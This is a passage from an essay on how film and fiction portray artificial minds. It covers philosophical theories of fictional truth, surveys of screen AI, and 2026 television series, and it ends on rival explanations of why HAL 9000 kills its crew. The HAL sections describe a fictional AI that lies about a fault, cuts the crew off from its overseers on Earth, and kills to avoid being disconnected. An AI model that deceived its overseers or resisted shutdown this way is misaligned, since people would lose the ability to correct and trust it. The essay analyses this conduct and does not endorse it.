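# How fiction portrays artificial minds, and whether audiences take the portrayals as claims

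## What it means to read a story as a claim

Artificial minds in fiction are computers, robots and programs that think, feel or act on aims of their own. Well-known film examples include HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Ava, the humanoid robot in *Ex Machina* (2014). Some seem conscious, some are dangerous, and some are both. The question of whether such portrayals affect what audiences believe about real machines is part of an older dispute about fiction in general. The ideas that stories educate people and that stories mislead them are both ancient, but Currie, Ferguson and colleagues point out in *Learning from Fiction* (2024) that attempts to test either idea are recent.

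Suppose somebody leaving a cinema says, "The robot is conscious." She may mean any of four things. She may be reporting a story fact, something true within the fiction, in this case that the robot has experiences. She may mean that engineers could in principle build such a machine. She may mean that one already exists or is coming. Or she may take the film as an allegory, a story whose events stand for something else, in which the robot might represent a servant whose employers never ask what she feels. The second and third meanings are real-world claims, which are claims about the actual world that a viewer attributes to a story. Evidence about actual machines bears on real-world claims but not on story facts.

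A viewer can accept one of these readings without accepting the others. She can be sure that the robot in the film is conscious and also sure that no real machine ever will be. She can accept the film's allegory, and think differently about how people treat servants, without learning anything about robots. In *Imagining Stories*, Van Leeuwen also distinguishes imagining that something is so from believing that it is so in the story. The viewer needs only the belief to summarise the plot, but if she flinches when engineers dismantle the robot, she is probably imagining as well.

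### Pretended assertion

Whether an audience can take a story as a claim may depend on whether the storyteller has made one. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) compared a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a second lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary, literal senses, but only Shanahan is making an assertion. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes, and she must believe it and be able to give evidence or reasons for it. It must also not be already obvious to her and her readers. Readers can fault her if she falls short on any of these, but it would make no sense to fault Murdoch in the same way, for example by objecting that the lieutenant never lived.

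On Searle's account, Murdoch pretends to make assertions, but without trying to deceive anyone. Her pretence is like impersonating President Nixon in a game of charades, rather than to get past the Secret Service. Author and readers share conventions that suspend the obligations of assertion without changing what the words mean, so "conscious" means the same in a story about a robot as it does anywhere else. No feature of the wording therefore marks a text as fiction. For Searle, the author's intention does that. How much else an intention can settle is a harder question, which the discussion of *Blade Runner* will return to.

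His account of plays also applies fairly well to film. He argued that a playwright mostly writes directions, like a recipe for a cake, rather than pretending to assert anything. The actors do the pretending. So when an actor playing a robot says "I am afraid," the screenwriter has given an instruction and the actor has pretended to speak as a machine, but neither has asserted anything about machines.

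Searle thought that authors can make serious claims about the world through fiction. He read the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, as a genuine assertion that Tolstoy placed in the novel but outside the story. He also thought that almost any important work conveys some message that appears nowhere in its text, so that an author performs a serious speech act by way of pretended ones. He could not say how authors do this, and he ended the essay by admitting that no general theory of it existed. A film director may sincerely intend a warning about artificial intelligence, but Searle's account does not explain how a viewer should get from the pretended events to that warning rather than to another message or none.

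Other philosophers have found Searle's account incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) records the objection that people also pretend to assert things when they mimic someone or speak ironically, without writing fiction. Many philosophers now focus on the audience's role instead. Kendall Walton, for example, treats a novel as a prop in a game of make-believe, like a tree stump that children pretend is a bear. The dispute matters little here because, on both views, a film can include a conscious robot without committing anyone to a belief about real robots.

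### How viewers complete a story

If the robot's consciousness is a story fact, something must make it one, and often no line of dialogue does. Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, yet it is true in the stories that Holmes has one. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) offers an explanation using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The relevant worlds are those where somebody tells exactly these stories as known fact instead of making them up. "In the Holmes stories, Holmes has a liver" is true if some such world where he has a liver differs less from our own, on balance, than any such world where he has none. The sentence meets this condition because a detective without a liver would be a needless departure from reality. Whether the liver is of average size has no answer, because nothing in the stories or in the real world favours one size over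 another.

Lewis saw a difficulty in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing down a bell-rope. Readers usually identify the snake as a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. So if real-world facts carry over into the story, Holmes was wrong. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014), a short blog post, quotes Lewis's remark that the story never quite says Holmes was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the more natural view that he was right, and that Conan Doyle's ignorance of a little-known biological fact does not affect what happens in the story.

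Lewis therefore gave a second analysis, which measures closeness from the worlds where the overt beliefs of the author's community are true, instead of from the actual world. Overt beliefs are those that more or less everyone holds and more or less everyone thinks everyone holds. This analysis avoids the problem with Holmes, but it has the odd result that God exists in a Victorian novel that never touches on religion, because Victorian England openly believed in God.

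Lewis's two analyses apply to a robot as they do to the snake. In an imaginary film, a household robot weeps when its owners sell it, and no character remarks on whether it feels anything. On Lewis's first analysis, whether it does depends on whether a real machine built that way would feel something, which nobody knows. On the second, it depends on what the community where the film was made openly believed about such machines. If that community had no common belief, the film leaves the question open.

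Viewers rarely experience it as open, and Friend (2017) offers a good explanation in *The real foundation of fictional worlds*. She argues that audiences assume everything true in reality is also true in the story, unless the work excludes it. She draws on reading experiments by the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues. In one of their stories, Tom steals money from the till of the shop where his friend Joe works, and later learns that Joe has lost his job over it. Participants then read a sentence about Tom's guilt more quickly than the same sentence with "pride" or "shyness" instead, though the story had named no emotion. They had already inferred the guilt from what they knew of people. Friend notes that readers treat the aliens of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* the same way, and would find the novel incomprehensible otherwise. Presumably audiences do this with robots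 too, since human psychology is the only psychology most viewers can draw on.

Readers also use other stories to work out what is true in the one they are reading. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes the audience as playing a game in which it pretends to learn history from several storytellers at once. A reader who meets a dragon called Scrulch may conclude that he breathes fire because dragons in other tales do, even if this tale never mentions it. Manuel García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, defends Lewis's theory in roughly this amended form. A viewer who has seen a dozen films in which robots have feelings has similar grounds for concluding that the robot in the next film has them too.

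When a fictional robot says it has feelings, that doesn't settle whether it has them in the story, because characters can lie or be wrong. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything, but in the world of the song he is lying.

A viewer may judge a film's weeping robot conscious because she already assumes that anything that weeps must feel. If she later cites the film as support for that assumption, she is using the assumption as evidence for itself.

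### From story to belief

People still form real beliefs from stories, sometimes with good reason. Lewis's postscripts describe several ways this can happen. In the simplest, author and readers understand that the author will not depart, on general matters, from what he believes is true. If the author is well informed, readers can then learn about the world by working out what is true in the fiction.

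Fiction can also lead readers to beliefs about what is possible. Lewis found it hard to tell whether a dignified beggar could exist. A story that portrayed one in enough detail would prove it possible, and an actor might prove it just as well. Fiction can lead to beliefs about the actual world too. Anyone who has lived for a while has plenty of evidence from which they have never drawn the conclusion. A story in which that conclusion is obviously true brings it to mind, and the reader asks whether it is true outside the story. Lewis wrote that asking the question is sometimes enough to know the answer.

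In that last case, nobody needs to have asserted anything, because the storyteller was only pretending and the reader posed the question herself and answered it from her own memory. A director may therefore be right to deny having made any claim about machines, but the denial may not change what viewers believe.

Along with his praise, Lewis warned that fiction can mislead. The author may be mistaken, or may deceive readers who trust him. A story may combine things that could not really exist together and persuade its audience that the combination is possible. And since people accumulate misleading evidence as well as good evidence, they believe some falsehoods as soon as they hear them.

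The conscious robot is a much weaker case than the dignified beggar. An actor can show dignity through conduct, but conduct can't show whether a machine that behaved the same way would feel anything, and the audience is watching a human being, who does feel. A similar doubt applies to novels. *A Defense Of Taking Some Novels As Arguments* (2014) holds that a believable novel argues indirectly for something about real human psychology and society just by being believable. Readers can judge whether a fictional person is believable because they have met enough people, but no one can say with confidence that they have met a conscious machine.

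### Consciousness, intelligence and danger

Viewers can also confuse consciousness, intelligence and danger, which have little to do with one another. Consciousness is having subjective experience, intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, and danger is the capacity to cause harm. A chess program on a laptop can beat a grandmaster, but it harms nobody and gives little reason to suppose that it feels anything. A hydraulic press can crush a hand but has neither intelligence nor experience. There is no agreed example of a machine that has only consciousness, but one can imagine a device that feels a dull ache and can do nothing about it.

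In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Iulia-Maria Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points to a large body of research that separates consciousness from intelligence, attention and language, although in humans they usually go together. An AI system can also be dangerous without feeling anything. It can do damage without malice by scoring well on a badly chosen measure of success, which engineers call reward hacking. When HAL kills a crew member, the killing and the danger are facts of the story, but whether HAL feels anything while doing it is a separate question.

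The real AI systems that people now compare with these characters are mostly language models. Developers train a language model to predict text, first on very large amounts of writing, including fiction, in a stage called pretraining. They usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests as an assistant. Comșa argues that a model's claim to be conscious is poor evidence that it is, because this training teaches it to imitate what people write, including how they describe their own feelings. A model's denial is also poor evidence, since developers usually steer the answer.

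Most experts, she reports, lean against the view that current systems are conscious and have less firm opinions about future ones. The public is less cautious. She cites a representative sample of American adults from Anthis and colleagues (2025), in which about 20% judged that sentient AI already existed. A viewer might take the same belief from a film about a conscious robot, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether these people got it from films, chatbots or the news.

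### "It is only a story"

People can learn facts about the world from a story they know is fiction, so a sceptic would be wrong to say that a sensible person takes nothing from a film. Someone who has never been to London can learn from the Holmes stories that it has a Baker Street and a Paddington Station. A writer on the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds calls this testimonial knowledge, in which the fiction carries a claim about the actual world and readers recognise it by what they expect of the genre. Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, for example, places an invented village, Umuofia, to the west of the real Nigerian city of Onitsha, and a careful reader will conclude that only the city is real.

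Searle's test for whether part of a story is a claim about the real world is to ask what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Holmes and Watson from Baker Street to Paddington by a route that London's streets do not allow, but not if no Dr Watson ever served in Afghanistan. What counts as a mistake also depends on the genre. Searle accepted that a character in Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* could reach a distant planet in a microsecond, because science fiction permits it, but the same journey in a Holmes story would be inconsistent with the other Holmes stories.

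By this test, the sceptic is partly right about the robot. If scientists one day established that no machine can be conscious, few people would call a film about a conscious robot mistaken, just as few now object to faster-than-light travel in films. But if the film were set in a real company's present-day laboratory and showed the company's engineers using a real technique to do something it cannot do, specialists could reasonably complain. A single film can contain both kinds of content, with nothing to show the audience which is which.

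Readers do not always take care to separate a story's factual claims from its inventions. Friend (2014), in *Believing in Stories*, accepts that people can learn ordinary facts from fiction, but observes that fictional texts usually mix truths with falsehoods, that hardly anyone checks them for accuracy, and that readers in psychological studies are less cautious than they should be. A reader who doubts what a story says about Paddington can look at a map. Comșa argues that no available method can directly settle whether an AI system has experiences, so audiences of HAL, Ava and their successors had to judge without such a check. Did they take the machine's mind as a fact of the story, as something possible, as something that already exists or is coming, or as a metaphor for something else, and on what grounds?

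## What film and television usually show

Viewers rely partly on their memories of other films to decide what a robot in a film feels, so it matters what those films have in common. Several researchers have recorded how machines are portrayed in large collections of stories. They chose their samples in very different ways, and only some studied film and television alone.

### Screen stories and researchers' concerns

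Chris Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts, compares what films and television suggest about AI with what specialists urge people to do about it. Noessel, who writes about interfaces in science fiction, listed screen stories from *Metropolis* (1927) to 2018 and noted the lessons, or "takeaways", each one offers, such as that AI will be evil or that it will want to become human. He then drew a list of recommendations, or "imperatives", from the manifestos of groups that think about the future of AI. He matched the two lists to see which recommendations had stories to go with them.

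Noessel found 22 of 49 recommendations about AI in at least one film or series. Screen stories deal with whether a machine's goals fit human welfare and whether anyone can switch it off. He found none about whether a machine can explain its decisions or say how sure it is of them, whether people can appeal its rulings to a human, or how society should manage the jobs it disrupts. The AIs he saw on screen all work reliably, so audiences don't see the harm that a merely unreliable one can do. He attributes some of these gaps to the needs of drama. Designing and testing software is slow and repetitive, so films show it in a montage at most.

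Twelve of the takeaways in Noessel's survey matched nothing in the manifestos. One, the tenth most common takeaway overall, is that machines become sentient or emotional by accident, as in *Electric Dreams* (1984), where a computer comes to life after a man spills champagne on it. Another, which appeared mostly between 1965 and 1985, is that AI is simply evil. A third is that a machine will come to value life by spending time around people, as in *Chappie*. About 74% of the AIs were robots, although a system with badly chosen goals can be dangerous without a body.

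Noessel did the sorting himself and says that it isn't scientific. It also measures something narrower than accuracy, because a film gets credit for raising a subject that specialists raise, however it treats that subject. To rank the shows most in line with the science, he gave one point for each match, subtracted five for each myth, and multiplied the total by the show's critics' score on Rotten Tomatoes. *Person of Interest* came first and *2001: A Space Odyssey* fourth. *The Terminator*, in which a killer cyborg travels through time, came eighth, partly because it shows what happens when people cannot shut a machine off.

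The manifestos are also dated. Noessel counted stories about machines as citizens, or as a servant class, among the pure fictions because the consensus in 2018 was that general AI was a long way off. In a 2026 paper on consciousness, Comșa, a researcher at a leading AI company, treats a closely related question as a current one.

### Machines that talk and feel

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) is a more formal study of 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Seven specialists (six critics and a writer) from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan helped choose the AIs. Two experts then scored each AI on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for traits such as consciousness, language and human shape. Their scores agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and the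 statistic allows for agreement by chance. The researchers used cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, to sort the AIs into four types.

The human type includes Astro Boy and several of Isaac Asimov's robots. Buddies, such as HAL, are usually vehicles or pieces of equipment that work alongside a person. Infrastructure AIs, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films, run networks and facilities. The machine type covers automatic devices that do one job and mostly don't learn.

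| Type | Number | Consciousness | Language | Human shape | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Of the 115, 97 belong to types whose average consciousness score is above 0.8. Those types also talk, while the machines that feel nothing hardly speak. Someone who grew up on such stories might well expect a fluent chatbot to have feelings.

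Human-type AIs have an average friendliness score of 0.84, and the infrastructure type averages 0.82 even though it includes Skynet. Rebellion may be less typical of fictional AI than its most famous examples suggest, but friendliness is only a rough guide to rebellion, since a friendly machine can still disobey.

These findings don't apply directly to film and television. Of the 115 AIs, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, and nearly all came from Japan or the United States. The specialists also wanted variety, so when several AIs were similar, they kept the original and left out the imitations. A character that studios copied fifty times would count once. The human type makes up 40% of the sample, but its share of what audiences watch could be very different.

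### Hopes and fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, looked for themes instead of traits. They surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope that AI will let them live much longer, and fear losing their identity in the process.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
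- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that humans will then have no need of one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will turn on them.

Cave and Dihal argue that control links each hope to its fear. The robot uprising is only one of the eight themes, and Cave, Coughlan and Dihal later surveyed members of the public about all eight in *Scary Robots* (2019).

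In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan objects to the sample, arguing that broad categories lose the history of each story and that pooling fiction with non-fiction ignores the difference between them. The second objection matters more here, because a futurist who predicts that people will upload their minds is making a claim, unlike a novelist who imagines it. A pooled sample can show which ideas about AI are circulating, but not which came from fiction.

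*Visions of AI in Popular Culture*, a report by students at SWPS University in Poland under the sociologist Kuba Piwowar, interprets science fiction films and series rather than counting their contents. It uses a market-research technique meant to uncover the basic structures that guide how people think about a subject. The percentages in the report come from an Ipsos survey of 1,008 Poles in May 2023. The main worries were that AI could take human form (48%), become independent of humans (47%) or form close relationships with them (45%). Each of these is a familiar film plot, and Piwowar believes that people's expectations are often shaped by screenwriters rather than business analysts. He may be right, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the worries came from films.

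The emphasis on human form worries people who care about policy. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), based on workshops with 150 experts, warns that humanoid machines and extreme futures exaggerate both hopes and fears and can misdirect debate over funding and regulation. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, also contrast the killer robot with AI's likely near-term effects. They interviewed technologists and writers about those effects while leading an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction.

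### Television in 2026

Noessel's and Osawa's samples end before chatbots became part of ordinary life. Several 2026 television series put AI in a more familiar setting, though this evidence is a few shows that journalists picked out rather than a systematic count.

In the third series of the BBC thriller *The Capture*, the detective Rachel Carey, acting head of London's counter-terrorism police, has been fighting a secret practice called Correction, in which officials hack security cameras and insert deepfakes to incriminate people they regard as enemies of the state. She discovers that senior military commanders are using it too, and her investigation leads to Simon, an AI system that plans and commands military operations and recalculates them as they unfold. Soldiers named it Simon because they do what Simon says, as in the children's game. It has ordered the killing of the home secretary,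 and the soldier who fired the shot shrugs that he is only a cog in the machine.

In takoekino.pro's *Как ИИ стал новым излюбленным злодеем телевизионных драм?* (2026), a Russian-language article on AI as television drama's new favourite villain, the programme's writer, Ben Chanan, explains why he finds this plausible. He argues that doctors in hospitals and on battlefields have always had to decide whom to treat first and that AI now helps them do so, which makes it easy to imagine an army using AI to design whole operations. He took the idea to an extreme by imagining a unit so dependent on its AI that it goes into an operation blind while the system keeps changing the target. He adds that a computer programmed to save the West no matter the consequences could act in unexpected ways.

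Only the last stage of this is invented, and Chanan presents it that way. He also says that the production researched its technology carefully and had military advisers. But the contact he describes in most detail is a former member of a secretive special-forces unit, who would know more about how the soldiers behave than about what Simon could do. The plot doesn't need Simon to have a face or feelings. The danger comes from people obeying a system whose reasons they can't check, which is close to one of the subjects Noessel found missing in 2018.

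Expert advice does not make a plot realistic, so viewers learn little about whether to believe a programme from hearing that it had expert advisers. In the second season of *Paradise*, the mysterious "Alex" turns out to be an AI-run quantum computer that can manipulate time. The writers consulted a senior figure from a quantum computing laboratory at Caltech, and the executive producer John Hoberg called the idea a legitimate theory.

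*VisionQuest*, a Marvel series due on Disney+ on 14 October 2026, returns to the humanlike machine. Its hero, Vision, is an android with a private digital environment called the Mindspace. According to the AV Club's *VisionQuest showrunner assures everyone the only AI on the show is fictional* (2026), the showrunner Terry Matalas used no generative AI but had his designers imitate its mistakes. The Mindspace has stairs that stop short and chairs half-buried in the walls. Real image generators make recognisable errors like these, so showing them could be a fair comment on current AI, but the series places them in the mind of an android whose inner life is a premise of the story.

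Comedies have portrayed AI as a workplace tool. TheWrap (2026) describes an episode of *Hacks* in which an investor wants to train a language model on the comedian Deborah Vance's archive of stand-up. Her young writer tells him that people like him keep calling AI inevitable while bringing it about themselves. Deborah turns the offer down, more because she doesn't want to take shortcuts in her comedy than on principle. No character wonders whether the model would have feelings.

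In the final season of *The Comeback*, the actress Valerie Cherish stars in a sitcom and has to hide from her colleagues that an AI writes it. The system, which the producers call "Al" to avoid suspicion, fixes a weak scene by offering 15 alternative lines. The director James Burrows, playing himself, finds every joke predictable and quits. The next script puts Valerie's character in jail for no reason, and the executives don't care. Al has a human name but no personality, and it does harm because the producers prefer a cheap script to a good one. The hospital drama *The Pitt* has a similar but smaller plot, in which AI transcription software gets a word wrong in a doctor's notes and a patient nearly receives dangerous treatment.

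Unreliable software and threatened jobs, both missing from Noessel's survey, have now appeared in popular television. Michael Patrick King, who co-created *The Comeback*, told TheWrap that the writers were reporting what is happening, without knowing how it will end. By Searle's test of what would count as a mistake, that remark means the series can be corrected. If no AI could write a passable sitcom scene, a critic could fairly say that King was wrong about the present.

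### Is accuracy the right test?

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, doubts that most fictional AI is about technology. In *Terminator won't save us*, a blog post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, she argues that films use machines to tell stories about people. On her reading, *The Terminator* expresses a wish for a saviour, *Ex Machina* is about a woman's emancipation, and *Battlestar Galactica* is about not knowing friend from foe. The AI in such stories has to be all-powerful or magical, which real AI is not.

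Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, points out that the 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* replaces the human rulers with an AI called Indra. She suspects that anyone filming Kafka's *The Trial* today would do the same with its faceless court. In both cases the machine stands for unaccountable power. If that is right, Noessel's penalty of five points for each myth rests on reading metaphors as factual claims. Osawa and colleagues give Hermann some support, as they also conclude that fiction mostly treats human-type AIs as metaphors for humans.

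Hermann's examples also suggest where her argument applies. Indra can take the place of a human government because the story needs only an unaccountable ruler. Much of *The Comeback* would stop making sense if Al were replaced with an underpaid ghostwriter, because its jokes depend on the particular ways a language model fails. Simon falls somewhere between the two, since a ruthless general could have ordered the same killing, but Chanan's reasoning about triage and dependence concerns AI itself. Hermann accepts that fiction can express real fears about technology as well as wider ones about power, so her argument is strongest against scoring every story by one standard.

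Hermann's own evidence suggests that viewers may take a machine literally even when its makers meant it as a metaphor. She describes a programmer, Aya Jaff, who finds that people who hear about her work in machine learning imagine Hollywood robots that might take over the world. Hermann also complains that science fiction distracts people from real problems such as biased data in policing, which would be unlikely if everyone understood its robots as metaphors.

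Heffernan makes the same charge against experts. She traces the fear of superintelligent machines to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control in the way Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes. The novel is a satire in which a society destroys its machines and spends years arguing over a laundry mangle, and Butler said its reasoning about evolving machines was a deliberately bad analogy. Heffernan concludes that Turing took a joke seriously. But Turing also gave his own reason, that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that argument can be judged separately from the novel. A smaller example, and one easier to accept, is a US Navy report that Kanta Dihal mentions in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. The report cites Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov devised to generate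 plots, though the citation doesn't show that anyone believed the laws would work.

Hermann could therefore be right about what the films mean while their audiences still draw false conclusions about machines. An experiment could test whether they do, whereas interpreting more films can't reveal what audiences conclude, and a survey of people's fears can't show where the fears came from. Researchers would randomly assign some people to watch *The Terminator* and others to watch a thriller without machines, then ask everyone how likely it is that real AI will turn on humans. They would also ask the first group what the film was about. If viewers who called it a story about tyranny were still more worried about real AI than the people who saw the thriller, recognising the metaphor would not have stopped them from taking it literally. If the film didn't change anyone's beliefs about AI, its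 technical errors would matter much less than Noessel fears.

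## HAL 9000: two explanations of why a machine kills

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968. Stanley Kubrick directed it and wrote it with the science-fiction novelist Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel of the same name followed that July. In both, HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* and kills all but one of its crew. The film doesn't explain why, but Kubrick later gave one explanation in an interview, and Clarke gave a different one in his novels. Viewers who accepted Kubrick's explanation would believe something different about real computers from those who accepted Clarke's.

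### What the film shows

Two of the astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake for the voyage, and three others are in hibernation. Early on, HAL tells a BBC interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake. When the interviewer asks whether HAL has feelings, Dave replies that HAL acts as if he does, because his programmers wanted him to be easy to talk to, but Dave doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

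The trouble begins while HAL and Dave are talking alone. HAL says he finds some things about the mission odd and mentions rumours of something dug up on the moon. Dave guesses that HAL is preparing a psychological report on the crew, and HAL agrees. Seconds later HAL announces that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts fetch the unit and find nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth also indicates that HAL is mistaken, and HAL blames human error.

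The film leaves unclear whether the report was a mistake or a lie. A lie would have served a purpose, because without the antenna the crew could not consult the people on Earth who were checking HAL's work. If it was a mistake, the cause was probably particular to HAL, since the identical computer didn't make it.

Dave and Frank shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree to disconnect him if he proves to be wrong. HAL watches through the window and reads their lips. *Hal's Ready for His Close-up*, an excerpt in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes how a shot of essentially a flashlight with a red bulb feels like a close-up of a character realising that his crewmates are about to betray him. HAL has no face, so viewers have to supply the reaction themselves, much as Friend's readers do with aliens.

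When Frank goes outside to put the unit back, HAL turns the pod on him and cuts off his air. While Dave is outside the ship recovering the body, HAL switches off the life support of the three hibernating astronauts. He then refuses to let Dave back in, saying that the mission is too important for Dave to put at risk, and that he knows the two men planned to disconnect him, which he cannot allow. These could be separate motives, or HAL might want to survive only because he thinks the mission depends on him.

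Dave gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one. HAL says that he is afraid, that his mind is going and that he can feel it. After he falls silent, a recorded briefing plays, in which an official, Heywood Floyd, says that HAL was the only one on board who knew the mission's real purpose. The audience learns that HAL was keeping a secret, but nobody in the film connects the secret with the deaths.

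Kubrick chose to leave this much unexplained. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017), a study based on Kubrick's archive, describes earlier plans for extensive narration and explanatory scenes. Kubrick dropped the narration and drastically cut the explanation. On Lewis's account of truth in fiction, the film alone may not settle why HAL kills, just as the Holmes stories don't settle the size of Holmes's liver.

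### Kubrick: a machine that could not bear to be wrong

A few days after the film opened, Charlie Kohler of the magazine *EYE* asked Kubrick why HAL rebels. Kubrick said that he didn't like to interpret the story. But in an interview with Joseph Gelmis from 1968 and 1969, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, he said that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility".

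This explanation matches how Kubrick imagined the character. Abrams quotes a February 1966 script, apparently written mostly by Kubrick alone, which says of HAL that "mentally and emotionally he is a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". The finished film is less definite, because its most direct statement on the subject is Dave's remark that he doesn't think anyone can say.

Kubrick also made a claim about real machines. He told Gelmis that people would soon live among machines with human intelligence and a human capacity for emotion, and that the film was meant to convey what this would be like. He said most advanced computer theorists believed that a computer more intelligent than humans and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy. It could then have a nervous breakdown, as HAL did. By Searle's standard this is an ordinary assertion, so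 Kubrick needed evidence for it, but he named none of the theorists.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that emotion-like states would be useful in a machine like HAL. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) presents an essay that the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in the 1990s, with an introduction by the machine learning researcher David Stork. Dennett argues that a machine acting in real time would benefit from states that work like emotions, shifting its attention and setting its priorities. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's experiments with brain-damaged people, whose lack of emotion impaired their practical decisions. The chess computer Deep Blue managed without such states, but it only had to deal with a chessboard. Dennett's argument doesn't show that these states are inevitable, and he leaves open whether they would count as real emotions.

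Kubrick's explanation doesn't account for HAL's mistaken fault report, which comes before his crisis and so can't have been caused by it. Dennett suggests why the mistake might not need a special cause. HAL uses heuristics, shortcuts that save time by leaving some possibilities unexamined, so he must sometimes miss the right answer. Dennett calls the idea of a heuristic computer that cannot err close to a contradiction, and quotes Alan Turing's 1946 remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Dennett considers this the weakest point in the story, but it fits Kubrick's explanation well, because HAL was bound to be wrong eventually and believed that he couldn't be.

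### Clarke: an order to lie

Clarke's novel does explain the first mistake. In the passages that LitCharts' *2001* quotes, HAL has spent the voyage hiding the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, although his makers built him to be truthful. Hiding it makes him feel "what, in a human being, would have been called guilt". The strain causes him to make errors, including the false report about the antenna unit, and these lead people to consider disconnecting him, which he regards as death. He decides to kill the crew, the source of his frustrations, and carry on with the mission alone.

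The secret therefore begins the events that lead to the killings but doesn't cause them by itself. According to LitCharts, the novel suggests that HAL might have endured the conflict if nobody had threatened to disconnect him.

Clarke's sequel, *2010*, puts the same explanation in more technical language. HAL develops a psychosis after getting trapped in a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop", which is apparently common among advanced computers that pursue goals on their own. Clarke invented the term, but it sounds like something from a textbook. In the internet post *Clarke, 2010, and "Hofstadter-Moebius loop"*, Foundalis (2001) takes up another reader's query about this "alleged" loop.

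Clarke also writes about guilt and fear, so his explanation is closer to Kubrick's than a contrast between logic and emotion would suggest. But Clarke's explanation still works without the feelings. HAL has instructions to report accurately to the crew and to keep something from them, and he can't fully obey both while they are alive to ask questions. With the crew dead, he has nobody to inform or deceive. His designers would have been horrified by this solution, but they hadn't ruled it out. It resembles reward hacking, because it satisfies the letter of both orders and defeats their purpose. Kubrick's explanation depends on HAL's emotional crisis, because without it HAL has no reason to kill anyone.

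The two explanations therefore support different claims about real machines. Viewers who accept Kubrick's may conclude that intelligent machines will have feelings that may make them dangerous, while those who accept Clarke's may conclude that people can make a machine dangerous by giving it badly specified instructions, whether or not it feels anything. Engineers can investigate the second claim by giving a system conflicting instructions and recording what it does, but they have no comparable way to check whether it is distressed.

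Some viewers judge the explanations by what they think real machines could do. A reviewer for Mind Matters (2026), writing about the film of *2010*, finds a programming loop a little easier to believe than the guilty conscience in Clarke's version, which he regards as "the toaster becoming sentient". But he can't see how a loop would lead HAL to decide to kill the crew. The word "loop" does suggest a computer that freezes or repeats itself, whereas Clarke's plot needs one that keeps looking for a way to satisfy its orders and arrives at killing people.

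### Garland: a machine with a goal

Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, gives a third reading in AI Podcast Clips' *Ava's Smile*. He considers his own robot, Ava, a conscious being but calls HAL neutral, because he doesn't think *2001* gives HAL a sophisticated emotional life. As he sees it, HAL acts to complete a mission. Garland compares him to "the paperclip", a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys everyone without hating anybody.

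On Garland's reading, the secret hardly matters. HAL kills because the astronauts intend to disconnect him and he can't complete the mission if they do. His remark that the mission is too important to jeopardise supports this reading. His false report of a fault is harder to explain this way, unless he invented the fault to stop people on Earth from interfering.

Garland says that HAL may feel fear on some level when he says "I'm afraid", or may have chosen the words most likely to make Dave stop. Dennett similarly distinguishes stock phrases that programmers have attached to suitable occasions from words that come from a state that functions as fear. The timing of the line fits either reading, because HAL would have reason to plead with Dave whether HAL was frightened or only calculating.

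None of the three readings makes HAL malicious, but he has that reputation. In The Conversation (2024), a film scholar who examined more than 50 films about AI calls HAL's motives ambiguous but still places him in a line of malevolent computers. Viewers who remember the four deaths and the calm voice may well forget that the film never shows HAL wishing anyone harm for its own sake.

### If the crew had known the secret

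If the people running the mission had allowed HAL to tell the astronauts everything, the outcome would depend on which of the three readings is correct and when he received permission.

| Reading | Before the false report | After the astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL |
|---|---|---|
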